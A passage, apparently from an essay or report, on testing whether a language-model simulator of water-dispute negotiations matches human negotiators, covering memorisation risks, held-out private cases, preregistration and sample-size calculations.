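Removing the names helps only if the model cannot identify the case from its other details. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of historical wars whose designers sensibly compared runs with and without the countries' real names. Models can also memorise general findings, so the agents in the 14 studies that relied mainly on well-known social patterns may have reproduced conformity or polarisation from published research.

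Testing on disputes that ended after the model's training data were collected is safer, but few exist for any recent model. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between people and models, only one of which, by Hewitt and colleagues, used new scenarios. For a negotiation simulator, the cleanest solution is to write new cases and keep them private until the test is over.

### A test for the ministry's simulator

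Public records seldom show who conceded what, so the ministry would have to collect its own comparison data. It could draw cases at random from a defined set of water disputes that differ in how scarce the water is, how many farms depend on it and what each party stands to lose. Four people would negotiate each case, and four simulated parties would then negotiate it with the same private instructions, deadline and definition of agreement. Former staff of farm associations, utilities and regulators would be better participants than students, and their pay should depend on how well they do for their side.

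Several human groups should negotiate some of the cases. If two groups given the same case reach the same kind of outcome only 70 percent of the time, a perfect simulation of people would also match a human group only 70 percent of the time.

The staff would use a third of the cases to write and adjust the prompts. They would then fix the model version, prompts and settings, and use the remaining cases only for the test. Before looking at those results, they would register the main outcome (the share of talks that end in full agreement) and the largest error they could accept. They would also register the patterns that the simulation must reproduce, such as how long talks last and whether failures follow unequal offers, and the changes of layout and model under which its forecast must still hold.

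The changed rule is the most important part of the test. In a randomly chosen half of the held-out cases, the present pumping limits stay in force if the parties fail to agree, which was the rule in all the cases used to adjust the simulator. In the other half, the ministry can impose its own cap if they fail. The simulator has to predict how much the new rule changes the human agreement rate, and it should do so better than a forecast of no change, a panel of experts and a set of short scripted negotiators like Andric's, since otherwise the language model adds nothing.

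To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50 to 70 percent, the ministry would need about 90 human groups under each rule, or 720 participants in total. Even then, the measured rise would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The test could probably reject a simulator that predicted no change, but not one that predicted half the true change.

A pilot with 80 people in 20 groups could still save most of that expense. If 12 of the groups reached agreement, the 95% Wilson interval for the human agreement rate would run from 39 to 78 percent. That would be enough to reject a simulator whose parties never agreed, or one whose parties agreed 95 percent of the time, as Andric's did under different conditions.

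People in a laboratory have less at stake than real negotiators, so a ministry whose simulator passed could then register a forecast before each real negotiation and score it afterwards by log loss. Collecting enough scores might take years, and the developer could withdraw the model in the meantime. The staff should therefore keep some of the human cases unused to test a replacement.
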